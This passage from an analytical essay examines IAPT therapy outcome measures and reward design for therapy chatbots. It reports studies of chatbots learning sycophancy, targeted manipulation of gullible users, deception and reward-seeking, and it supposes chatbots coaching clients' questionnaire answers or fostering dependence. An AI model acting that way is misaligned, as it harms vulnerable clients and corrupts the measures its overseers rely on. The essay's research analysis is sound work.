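The rules contain a loophole, however. When the specific questionnaire is missing, the calculation uses the GAD-7 instead. Take the client with contamination fears, and suppose that treatment produces these scores:

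| Questionnaire | Cutoff | First score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| GAD-7 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Obsessive-Compulsive Inventory | 40 | 70 | 55 |

Leaving the inventory off the record changes the client's status from still a case to reliably recovered. One worker in Cotton's survey reported being told not to upload questionnaires that showed a specific anxiety disorder, so that the service could discharge clients and count them as recovered. The worker added that people often came back within weeks.

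### The case for the targets

David Clark, the program's national clinical adviser, argues in the manual's foreword that the program achieves, on a large scale, results that many people would expect only in trials. It has outcome data for 98.5% of patients who have a course of treatment, because patients complete a questionnaire at every session and there is nearly always a last score. Before IAPT, most services measured symptoms only at the start and end of therapy, so they had no final score for many patients who left unexpectedly. Those patients tended to have done less well, and services overestimated their success as a result.

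Published figures also let services learn from one another. NHS England reports that results are better in services with shorter waits, fewer missed appointments and more sessions per patient, and best where patients average around nine or ten sessions. In August 2026 the average was 8.3. The link between more sessions and better results suggests that services don't achieve high recovery rates mainly by discharging people at their first good score, since that would probably mean fewer sessions. But well-staffed services can offer shorter waits and more sessions while also differing in other ways that may affect results. Services in poorer areas, for example, tend to have worse results, although the gap narrows when the analysis accounts for how they are organized.

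An early comparison of treatments gives another reason to think that the scores reflect something real. In the first 32 services, patients with depression recovered at the same rate with cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) as with counseling, but patients with anxiety disorders recovered more often with CBT. This pattern is consistent with national guidelines, which recommend both treatments for depression but only CBT for anxiety disorders. Invented scores or politeness toward therapists are unlikely to explain it, since they should raise the scores for both treatments and both conditions. However, the comparison was not randomized, so patients who had counseling for anxiety may have differed from those who had CBT.

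NHS England has also changed its measures in ways that answer some of the criticism. Reliable recovery excludes clients like Dan and Grace. An earlier target counted everyone who attended a single treatment session, which rewarded services for seeing many people briefly, so the program now focuses on the number who attend at least two. A service could still get around this by adding one workshop after an assessment and calling that a course of treatment, which the manual specifically discourages. The Health Foundation valued the original targets for pairing the number of people treated with the share who recovered, because pressure on one alone could harm the other.

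The manual calls targets "a double-edged sword" that can feel oppressive under poor leaders. In *Slaves to the machine*, an article published by the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, Gillian Proctor of the University of Leeds describes interviews with 15 practitioners, all of whom spoke of exhaustion and pressure. Proctor concluded that services needed compliant clients to meet their targets.

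### What the records can't show

People tend to start therapy at a low point and often improve afterward even without treatment, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The program's records have no untreated comparison group, and Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, argues that the recovery rate can't be interpreted without allowing for this effect. Suppose a woman's PHQ-9 score drifts between 6 and 14 over the year, with or without therapy. If she refers herself in a week when it is 14 and finishes in a week when it is 8, she counts as reliably recovered, provided her anxiety is low.

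The records can't establish how many of the roughly 48% who reliably recover do so because of treatment. They also don't support the strongest criticism, Scott's conclusion that people who complete treatment do no better than people given a placebo. The service has no placebo group, and patients in placebo trials may have had different problems or been less ill. Clark's comparison of the service with trial results has the same weakness.

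Independent assessment would help with the separate problem of self-reported scores. Scott (2018), in *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT)*, used a standardized diagnostic interview with 90 clients and concluded that "only the tip of the iceberg" fully recovered. But Scott met them as an expert witness in personal injury cases. Injured people in legal disputes may recover less often than other clients, so their results can't be generalized to the whole program.

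The scores also stop at discharge. PoliticsHome reports that services are not obliged to follow patients up, and that one London trust, Camden and Islington, did not routinely offer a six-month appointment. A recovery that lasts years therefore looks the same in the records as one that lasts a fortnight. Someone outside the service could contact a random sample of former patients six months later, including those who came only once. To find out whether longer treatment causes better results, services could randomly offer some patients more sessions than others and follow up both groups.

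## Training experiments: chatbots rewarded with user ratings

Managers of a health service can raise its recovery rate by coaching patients or discharging them early. A chatbot can learn similar shortcuts without anyone suggesting them, because training makes it repeat whatever behavior earned a high reward. Which shortcuts it learns depends partly on how the developer adds up the ratings.

### One reply, three rewards

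Suppose that a client rates every reply from 1 to 5, that r(t) is the rating of reply number t, and that the session has N replies. When the program gives reply t, a developer could train it to raise any of these:

turn-level reward = r(t)

session-level reward = r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(N)

delayed reward = symptom score at the start − symptom score at week twelve

Now the client with contamination fears asks "Am I safe?" with forty minutes and 12 replies to go. (All the ratings here are invented.) Reassurance earns an average of 4 per reply, since the first answer gets a 5 but the certainty soon fades. Leaving the question open earns a 2 for each reply while the client is uneasy, and a 5 for each one after the fear has eased or the client has realized something new. If the unease lasts for k replies, the total for leaving the question open is:

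2k + 5 × (12 − k) = 60 − 3k

This beats the 48 points for reassurance only if k is less than 4.

| What the developer rewards | Reassuring | Leaving the question open |
|---|---|---|
| The rating of the next reply | 5 | 2 |
| All 12 ratings, if the unease lasts for 3 replies | 48 | 51 |
| All 12 ratings, if the unease lasts for 6 replies | 48 | 42 |
| All 12 ratings, if the session ends before any relief | 48 | 24 |
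| Fall in GAD-7 score after twelve weeks of the same approach | 1 | 8 |

A session total can therefore favor discomfort only if relief or insight arrives early in the session. The client at the door handle was uneasy for twenty minutes, or about six replies, which is too long for the total to favor the discomfort. A single rating at the end gives less weight to the unpleasant middle, so a client who has calmed down by then may rate the session as highly as a reassuring one.

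The delayed reward favors the better approach here, but it is one number for twelve weeks of replies. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem. Feedback gets sparser and noisier the longer developers wait for it, so they tend to train on plentiful signals, such as immediate approval.

### Therapy-talk and its simulated users

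*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of what a chatbot can learn from immediate approval. In the paper's therapy-talk setup, a simulated user described a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs. The chatbot replied once, and the user's reaction was converted into a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played both parts. The simulated users badly wanted to do something harmful and liked replies that supported them. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings and ran another round.

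The chatbot had already had safety training and at first gave almost no harmful replies. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users to take drugs, steal or be violent, and sometimes advising them how to do it. Models from another family, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

Williams and colleagues accept that many people in a therapy-like conversation might rate difficult truths higher than approval of something they know is bad for them. They therefore ran versions of the experiment in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognize them from background details, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on it. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. It still learned to do this when the details did not mention gullibility.

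Users who reward hard truths would therefore get them, but their ratings wouldn't protect users who reward comfort. This is especially worrying when users seek reassurance, because the people who most want to hear that they are safe may be the ones whose disorder reassurance worsens. The problem would also be easy to miss. If 2% of users get harmful replies and a developer reads 50 random conversations, there is a 36% chance that none comes from those users.

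The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. The second, having another model filter out harmful conversations, often helped more. But in therapy-talk, the borderline conversations that remained were enough to teach the chatbot to give clearly harmful replies. In a separate setup about booking tickets, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of traveling instead.

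The experiment was artificial in several ways. A language model generated the ratings, the simulated users asked for encouragement in dangerous behavior rather than ordinary comfort, and the advice couldn't affect anyone's life outside the conversation. The results show that this kind of training can lead a chatbot to exploit a weakness in ratings, but not how common that weakness is among real users.

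### Ratings from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test on a chatbot already in public use. The researchers trained two versions to attract "Love" reactions, one moderately and one aggressively, and compared them with the existing chatbot on at least a million prompts each. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one, which also began to end conversations unnecessarily. An AI therapist that learned this habit might say a warm goodbye just as an exercise was getting difficult.

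A better-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

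Before the release, automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' approval. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

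The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI also says ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Still, unlike therapy-talk, this case involved real people, and they approved of a model that OpenAI soon judged unsafe to leave in use.

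Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example because Claude wrote a user's entire message to a romantic partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and the conversation contained signs of regret, such as "it wasn't me", but above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings can therefore capture harm that users notice before rating, but may miss harm that appears later. For example, someone with OCD who gets an answer about a door handle may give it a thumbs up at noon and not start doubting again until the evening.

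These comparisons don't show how the same people would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which companies train to predict which replies people prefer and then use to supply the reward. This model was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing its highest-scored reply from up to 32 candidates barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. So a developer can dilute the bias in raw ratings, but this model did not eliminate disempowering replies.

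### Do people choose flattery?

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

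The other 45.4% preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot, which supports the view that many people don't simply reward agreement. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. But training on the majority's choice would still make a chatbot more flattering.

The effects of flattery seem to outlast the conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with one of the three kinds of chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point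 scale), although they spent about as much time with other people.

Continued use is no better proof of benefit than a rating. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 adults in the United States who already used chatbots for emotional support. Some kept using the chatbot despite worrying about one-sided validation, because therapy cost too much or they had no one else to talk to.

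### Asking about usefulness instead of comfort

If people choose flattery because it is comforting, and not because of the advice it contains, a developer could ask them about the advice separately. Some session questionnaires already make a similar distinction between depth and smoothness. Research on sycophancy suggests that the question would need specific wording.

When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 391 people to rate a chatbot, the sycophantic version scored much higher than the neutral one on making people feel validated (d = 0.73), but about the same on practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). Asking about practical advice would therefore at least not have rewarded flattery. In the three-week study, however, people rated their conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful overall, so asking whether a conversation was helpful may measure much the same thing as asking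 whether people liked it.

Even when the question is specific, the answer depends on what the client knows at the time. The client at the door handle may find "You're safe" very useful. Reassurance would be less likely to produce a yes to a question such as "Did you learn anything you could use the next time you feel this doubt?", but nobody has yet shown that the answer predicts recovery.

Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose the kind of help they want, including a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. A client who had agreed in advance to go without reassurance could rate the program on whether it kept to that plan, and might rate an uncomfortable reply highly. Anderson and colleagues would also reward the program for later signs of benefit, such as less regret and steady progress toward the user's goals.

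### Learning what the grader wants

Better questions may not be enough if a model learns to please whoever scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in training. None of these versions had received safety training.

The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One set described company leaders who valued honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leaders, so any difference in behavior had to come from those beliefs.

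| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. By the late stage, the model's honesty depended largely on whether it predicted that honesty would score well.

If the same thing happened to an AI therapist, it might withhold reassurance when it predicted that a clinician would rate the conversation and give reassurance when it predicted that the client would. Tests by clinicians would then be poor evidence of how it treats clients on its own. This is speculative because the experiments used coding and honesty tasks, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others.

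### What myopic training prevents

Chatbots can also learn to give advice that raises their ratings later in a conversation. In another setup, Williams and colleagues had users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to play down the risks. An AI therapist might likewise make a client dependent on it so that the client would be more grateful in later sessions.

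Myopic training removes this incentive because r(t) is the only reward, so the program is not rewarded for changing how the client will rate it tomorrow. The drawback is that a reply is also not rewarded for good effects that come later, as in the earlier example of the exposure and the holiday chat.

Myopic training also doesn't stop a chatbot from learning to reassure users, because the answer "You're safe" gets a rating of 5 immediately. In Therapy-talk, the chatbot became harmful even though training was already myopic, since each conversation was only one reply long.

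### Approval in advance

A method from Google DeepMind tries to keep the protection of myopic training while restoring credit for long-term benefits. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add a second term to the reward for each step:

reward for a reply = immediate reward + overseer's approval

In MONA, the overseer approves a step according to how useful it is likely to be later, without waiting to see its results. In one test, a model first wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. A model trained on the total reward for both steps learned to write easy tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA got no credit at the first step for passing the tests later, so it had no reason to make them easy. Its code scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones.

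Suppose the client who asks "Am I safe?" immediately rates reassurance 5 and leaving the question open 2, while the overseer scores them −2 and +3. The totals are 5 − 2 = 3 for reassurance and 2 + 3 = 5 for leaving the question open, so training now favors leaving it open. To outweigh the client's preference, the overseer must score leaving the question open more than 3 points above reassurance, unless the developer leaves out the client's rating.

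Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because flattery works in a single step. The protection in this example comes from the overseer's knowledge of OCD. An overseer who liked soothing replies would make matters worse. In 2025, the researchers also advised against using MONA on current systems, because it may lower performance and developers could still catch most cheating in other ways.

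The overseer's approval must not depend on the results of the program's own actions. When the researchers based approval on simulated results, the program cheated again. In therapy, if the overseer waited for the client's next questionnaire before giving approval, the program could again gain by influencing the client's answers. The overseer could still use findings from earlier trials of a treatment.

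To judge the reply to "Am I safe?", an overseer would need to know whether the client has asked before, whether the question is a compulsion or a request for missing information, and whether the client has agreed to go without an answer. They would also need to judge whether there is real danger and whether the client is close to quitting. Much of this is not in the conversation. Even an overseer who knew all of it might judge the reply wrongly, because therapists are poor at predicting which clients will do badly, as Lambert reports. MONA doesn't need perfect foresight, and in a simple computer game it could work with noisy approval if the program also looked a few steps ahead. But if the overseer made consistent errors, such as from a belief that good therapy has to hurt, the program would learn to make them too.

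Clinicians can at least recognize a poor reply. In *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three licensed practitioners compared counselors' original replies with subtly flawed ones written by language models, and preferred the originals in 86%, 92% and 94% of 200 pairs. Automatic graders were much less reliable on the full set, which covered six sessions per client. The flaws came from a list of 21 bad experiences that clients have reported, including fear of the therapy process and unpleasant feelings during therapy. Exposure therapy causes both, so a grader could do well on such a test partly by learning to avoid discomfort. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) proposes that clinicians write rules for when a challenging reply should score higher than an affirming one. Such rules would make the clinicians' reasoning easier to check, but the idea is untested.

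Another option is to show people the likely consequences before they rate. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained AI advisers on ratings from language models that stood in for users and saw a simulated outcome before rating. In simulations and in separate experiments with real people, these advisers served users better than advisers trained on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. A client with OCD might rate the reassurance "You're safe" lower after reading that they would ask for it again nine times that week. But the simulation would have to predict the course of OCD correctly, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that a program can learn to exploit feedback based on outcomes.

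Developers can also grade the whole session with an expert rubric. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score ten-turn conversations with simulated patients on nine skills of cognitive behavioral therapy, such as setting an agenda and working collaboratively. The reward was the sum of the nine scores, each scaled from 0 to 1, minus 0.1 for each type of safety failure. After training, the average skill score from human experts rose from 0.15 to 0.57, or from about 0.9 to 3.4 on the original scale of 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory. Safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The penalty looks small, because one extra point on a single skill adds 0.17 to the reward, more than the 0.1 subtracted for ignoring a crisis. The rubric also measures a therapist's skill, not a client's recovery, and the simulated patients had no symptoms to measure twelve weeks later.

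## Trials of therapy chatbots and symptom questionnaires as reward

Researchers can measure real clients' symptoms weeks later, and several teams have used the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 to see whether chatbot users improve. A developer could also train a chatbot on the change in those scores. This reward would not favor comfort for its own sake, but the chatbot could increase it by influencing clients' answers as well as by helping them.

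### Comparisons with waiting lists, ChatGPT and a book club

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that composes its own replies, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They used advertisements on Meta to recruit 210 adults who had depression or generalized anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, then randomly assigned 106 to four weeks of Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group, according to Gallagher (2026) in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*.

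People on the waiting list improved about half as much as people who used Therabot. The 3.7-point difference is a worthwhile benefit, but Therabot's responses may not account for all of it, because people who know they are waiting for treatment may feel less hopeful than people who have just started it.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a randomized feasibility trial that compared an AI therapy app, which encouraged people to express their feelings and set goals, with ChatGPT. PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 2.7 points with the app and 2.5 with ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both drops were smaller than 3.3 points, which researchers commonly treat as the smallest change that matters to patients.

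Gallagher also reports a longer trial, by Norell and colleagues, of a chatbot called Rosie. The 400 participants came from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States and were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half could use Rosie, and the other half joined a monthly children's book club. After a year, the Rosie group averaged 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 (95% confidence interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher) and 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7 (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher).

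These intervals make an average benefit of much more than a point unlikely. However, the median scores at the start were only 3 on the PHQ-9 and 2 on the GAD-7, so most participants had little room to improve. According to Veeva's trial listing, *Rosie the Chatbot*, participants ask Rosie about maternal and infant health and give its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, so it isn't a therapist either. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how a therapy chatbot would affect people with depression.

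Reviews that combine trials suggest a small benefit. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health*, which covered research published before late May 2023, pooled 15 randomized trials and found a fairly large effect on depression (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.12). *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a newer review of 20 randomized trials of generative AI, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. That review found a smaller effect on depression (g = 0.21, 0.02 to 0.41), meaning the average user did better than about 58% of the comparison group. The effect on anxiety (g = 0.14) could be due to chance.

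Even the result for depression is fragile. Its confidence interval included zero when the reviewers used a more cautious statistical method. They judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. The reviews covered different programs and comparison groups, so the drop from 0.64 to 0.21 doesn't show that chatbots got worse.

### Three groups of Ash users

Ash is a mental health app from Slingshot AI. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 Ash users for ten weeks. The team included Slingshot employees. All users scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 at the start. Average scores fell from 15.5 to 10.2 on the PHQ-9 and from 13.1 to 9.4 on the GAD-7.

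The study had no comparison group. Hull and colleagues argue that the improvement was larger than published estimates of spontaneous recovery and of the placebo effect of digital treatments. But Ash users' depression scores fell by 5.3 points in ten weeks, and the scores of people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial fell by only about a point less in eight weeks. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed, but it gives an idea of how much of the fall might have happened without Ash.

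The researchers also left out anyone who didn't complete at least one follow-up questionnaire, so someone who tried Ash once and disliked it would not appear in the results. Many of the people excluded from the initial 1,808 user records were ineligible for other reasons.

A statistical model divided the 305 users into three groups according to how their depression, anxiety, social support and daily activity changed:

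| Group | Users | Alliance with Ash at week 2 (12 to 60) | When average depression and anxiety fell below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving rapidly | 29 (9.5%) | 53.0 | By week 2 |
| Improving | 129 (42.3%) | 45.6 | By week 4 |
| Non-responders | 147 (48.2%) | 42.4 | Not during the study |

Nearly half of the users therefore changed very little. *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*, an article by Nebius, which supplies Slingshot's computing power, gives a more favorable result, with 76% of users reporting less depression. Both can be true if the 76% includes people whose scores fell by only a point or two.

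### Why alliance and use don't explain the improvement

Ash users who rated their alliance with the chatbot higher at week two had improved more by week six. The alliance accounted for 9% of the variation in depression and 11% in anxiety, similar to the 8% found in face-to-face therapy. But the rapidly improving group was already below the clinical cutoffs by week two. Those users may have rated Ash highly because they felt better, as clients of human therapists also tend to do.

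In both improving groups, people who used Ash for more days and minutes had larger falls in depression, relative to the pattern among non-responders. That comparison is partly circular because the researchers defined the groups by their symptom changes, so non-responders had little improvement for extra use to predict. Hull and colleagues also measured use and symptoms over the same two weeks, so people might have used Ash more because they had more energy.

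Heavier users of Rosie scored 1.63 points higher on the GAD-7 anxiety scale (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 3.09), although they also slept half an hour longer. Anxious parents probably ask more questions, but Rosie's answers might also have given them more to worry about. The researchers paid users 50 cents per question, up to $45, so some parents may have asked questions for the money.

In a 2026 randomized trial by Anat Schoshani and colleagues, university students who used a conversational AI for twelve weeks had lower anxiety than students in face-to-face group therapy. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI used it more, and that alliance was indirectly associated with improvement. This link may not be causal, because students were randomly assigned to treatments but not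 to a strong or weak alliance. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes a passage from the paper in which the researchers recommend the AI mainly as an addition to care or an early intervention.

### Soothing a client in the middle of exposure

An average fall in symptoms doesn't show whether a chatbot can help someone through productive discomfort. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy. Three language models judged the replies of four others. All four scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for acknowledging what the patient had said, but in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness.

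The models typically erred by reassuring patients falsely, inserting crisis information into a planned exercise, or directing patients' attention away from the memory they were recounting. Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be agreeable and cautious. But a program may be right to stop an exercise when it can't see a very distressed person and has no clinician to call on. The scenarios also didn't include later outcomes, so they can't show which replies would have helped.

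If a developer based the reward on a client's symptoms weeks later, the program could learn when to continue an exercise despite the client's distress. Human ratings and automatic judgments of a single reply don't contain that information.

### What Slingshot rewards

Nebius says Slingshot's reward for Ash gives the most weight to a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts. The reward also uses signals from users, including their ratings, whether they return to the app, and cues in their language, along with a general language model's comparisons of replies. This is a supplier's promotional account of a customer, and it doesn't give the exact weights.

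According to the same account, effective support often involves tension, and Slingshot worked extensively on teaching Ash to push back. Clinicians' comparisons could reward pushing back, but users' ratings and return visits could reward Ash for avoiding it. Whether people return to the app is also an ambiguous sign of benefit, since Hull and colleagues report that 22.3% of those who stopped using Ash before week six had already improved.

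Nebius says the clinicians' comparisons align Ash with good long-term outcomes, but a clinician comparing two replies can only predict those outcomes. Neither Nebius nor Hull and colleagues list changes in PHQ-9 or GAD-7 scores among the training signals. Users in the ten-week study completed both questionnaires in the app, so Slingshot could check whether the replies clinicians prefer lead to better scores.

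### How many clients a comparison needs

Suppose that a developer does use symptom scores, and wants to know whether a new version of a program is better than the old one. It assigns users to the versions at random and compares their scores after twelve weeks. The number of users it needs for each version is:

users per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of size d. For a d of 0.3, the result is 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 users per version. If 30% of users don't complete the final questionnaire, the developer has to start with 250 per version.

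| Real difference between versions (d) | Users needed per version |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

A popular app could easily recruit that many people. Training is harder because the program must also learn which of its replies affected the outcome. Users in the Ash study exchanged an average of 633 messages with it, so one final score has to serve as feedback on hundreds of replies.

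Suppose that leaving a question open once lowers a client's final score by 0.05 points. If scores vary between clients with a standard deviation of 6, that is a d of about 0.008, and detecting it would take around 226,000 clients per version. If the program makes the same choice 40 times with each client, and the effects add up, the difference grows to 2 points, a d of 0.33. Detecting that would take about 142 clients per version. Symptom scores are therefore much more useful for comparing consistent ways of doing therapy than for judging single replies.

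The wait is another obstacle, because a developer can complete only about four rounds of training a year if each round requires scores from week twelve.

### Changes that the program didn't cause

A simple reward would be the client's first score minus the last one. It would credit the program with any recovery that would have happened anyway, such as the 4.2 points on Therabot's waiting list. The developer can subtract the average improvement of similar clients:

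credit for each reply = this client's improvement − average improvement of similar clients

If a client improves by 8 points and similar clients improve by 5, every reply to that client gets a credit of 3. Subtracting the 5 removes the average effect of natural recovery, but it doesn't remove the effect of an individual client's good luck. If the client improved because of a new job, the program's replies still get the credit, including any careless ones.

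Regression to the mean inflates the simple reward too. Suppose that people interested in an app average 9 on the PHQ-9, and that scores two weeks apart correlate at 0.8. People who scored 15.5 the first time would average:

9 + 0.8 × (15.5 − 9) = 14.2

They would seem to have improved by 1.3 points without any help. An app that accepts only people with high scores, or invites people to join when they feel worst, will show this effect.

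Timing also matters, because the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 cover symptoms over the previous two weeks. In a hypothetical example, one client with contamination fears starts exposure in week five, while a similar client gets reassurance throughout.

| Week | GAD-7 with exposure from week 5 | GAD-7 with reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 |
| 6 | 16 | 12 |
| 8 | 11 | 13 |
| 12 | 7 | 14 |

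A reward based on week six would favor reassurance by 4 points, and one based on week twelve would favor exposure by 7. Trials of trauma therapy found no average worsening at the midpoint, so most clients may not have such a clear temporary decline. But a program could still learn to avoid difficult work in the two weeks before a questionnaire. If clients fill one in every two weeks, as Ash users did for the first six weeks, the questionnaires cover every day.

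### Lower scores without recovery

The simplest way to lower scores without helping anyone is to coach clients on their answers. Workers say some managers in the English health service asked them to do this. A chatbot could remind a client of a good night's sleep and suggest that "nearly every day" is an exaggeration. If the client lowers five PHQ-9 answers by one step each, the total falls by 5 points, almost as much as the average Ash user's total fell in ten weeks.

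A subtler method is to change what the client counts as a symptom. Both questionnaires measure how often a problem has bothered the person. A client with panic disorder who learns that a racing heart is harmless may be less bothered by it, which is part of recovery. But a chatbot could also convince someone who worries for hours every evening that everyone does this. The GAD-7 score might fall by the same amount in both cases, so the reward wouldn't distinguish good therapy from bad.

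Avoidance can also lower a GAD-7 score, and the chatbot can become a means of avoidance. If it answers every anxious question at any hour, the client may feel calm for as long as the app works. Their score would then fall, but the GAD-7 does not measure their dependence on the app.

The reward also depends on the first score, so a program could increase its reward by raising that score. A client who spends twenty minutes describing everything that is going wrong before filling in the first PHQ-9 will probably start with a higher score and show a larger improvement later. Driving away clients who are doing badly would also raise the average improvement, unless the developer follows up with everyone who leaves.

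A delayed reward gives exposure credit for its later benefits, but it also brings back the incentive to influence clients' later answers, which myopic training largely removes. If a warm remark in week 2 makes a client want to please the program, and the client therefore answers more generously in week 12, training will reinforce the remark.

The risk seems greater when people feel attached to the program and complete the questionnaire inside it. Ash users tended to agree that they sensed Ash was emotionally with them, with an average of 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The questionnaire on attachment also included the statement "I would like Ash to be proud of me even still." A person who feels that way might hesitate to report that nothing has improved. (Attachment can also help, of course, if it gives someone the courage to try a difficult exercise.)

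### Better measurements and separate checks

Some of these shortcuts are easy to prevent. The developer can give the first questionnaire before the first chat, give later ones outside the chat, and hide the scores from the program. These steps don't stop a program from influencing how clients see their symptoms over many weeks.

Interviews are harder to manipulate than questionnaires. A trained interviewer who doesn't know which version a client used can ask for examples, notice contradictions, and check for avoidance that the GAD-7 misses. Comparing two versions with 175 clients each would require 350 final interviews, which is affordable for an occasional test but not for routine training on every user. Clients would still describe their own symptoms, so a program that had changed how they think about those symptoms could influence the interview too.

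Measures of behavior depend less on interpretation than symptom questionnaires do. A client who washes after touching door handles could touch one without washing while an assessor watches, or record the minutes spent washing each day. In the Ash study, users reported spending time with someone from outside their household 2.1 times a week, up from 1.4. Although these figures were self-reported, a count of visits is easier to check than a feeling. Behavior is also an imperfect reward, because a program rewarded for bus rides might push a terrified client to board a bus before the client had agreed to go.

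Long follow-up helps reveal whether clients depend on a chatbot or got only temporary relief from it. Suhas and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 trials in which chatbots' benefits peaked at around eight weeks and were undetectable after three months. A developer could contact clients several months after treatment, preferably when they have not used the program for a few weeks. Without it, clients should cope if they learned to tolerate doubt but may get worse if they relied on its reassurance.

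Random assignment controls for natural recovery and regression to the mean. The developer still has to count clients who drop out, and avoid testing so many versions that one looks better by chance. In 20 independent comparisons with no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is about 64%. Random assignment also doesn't protect against coached answers, because the version that was better at coaching clients' answers would get better scores.

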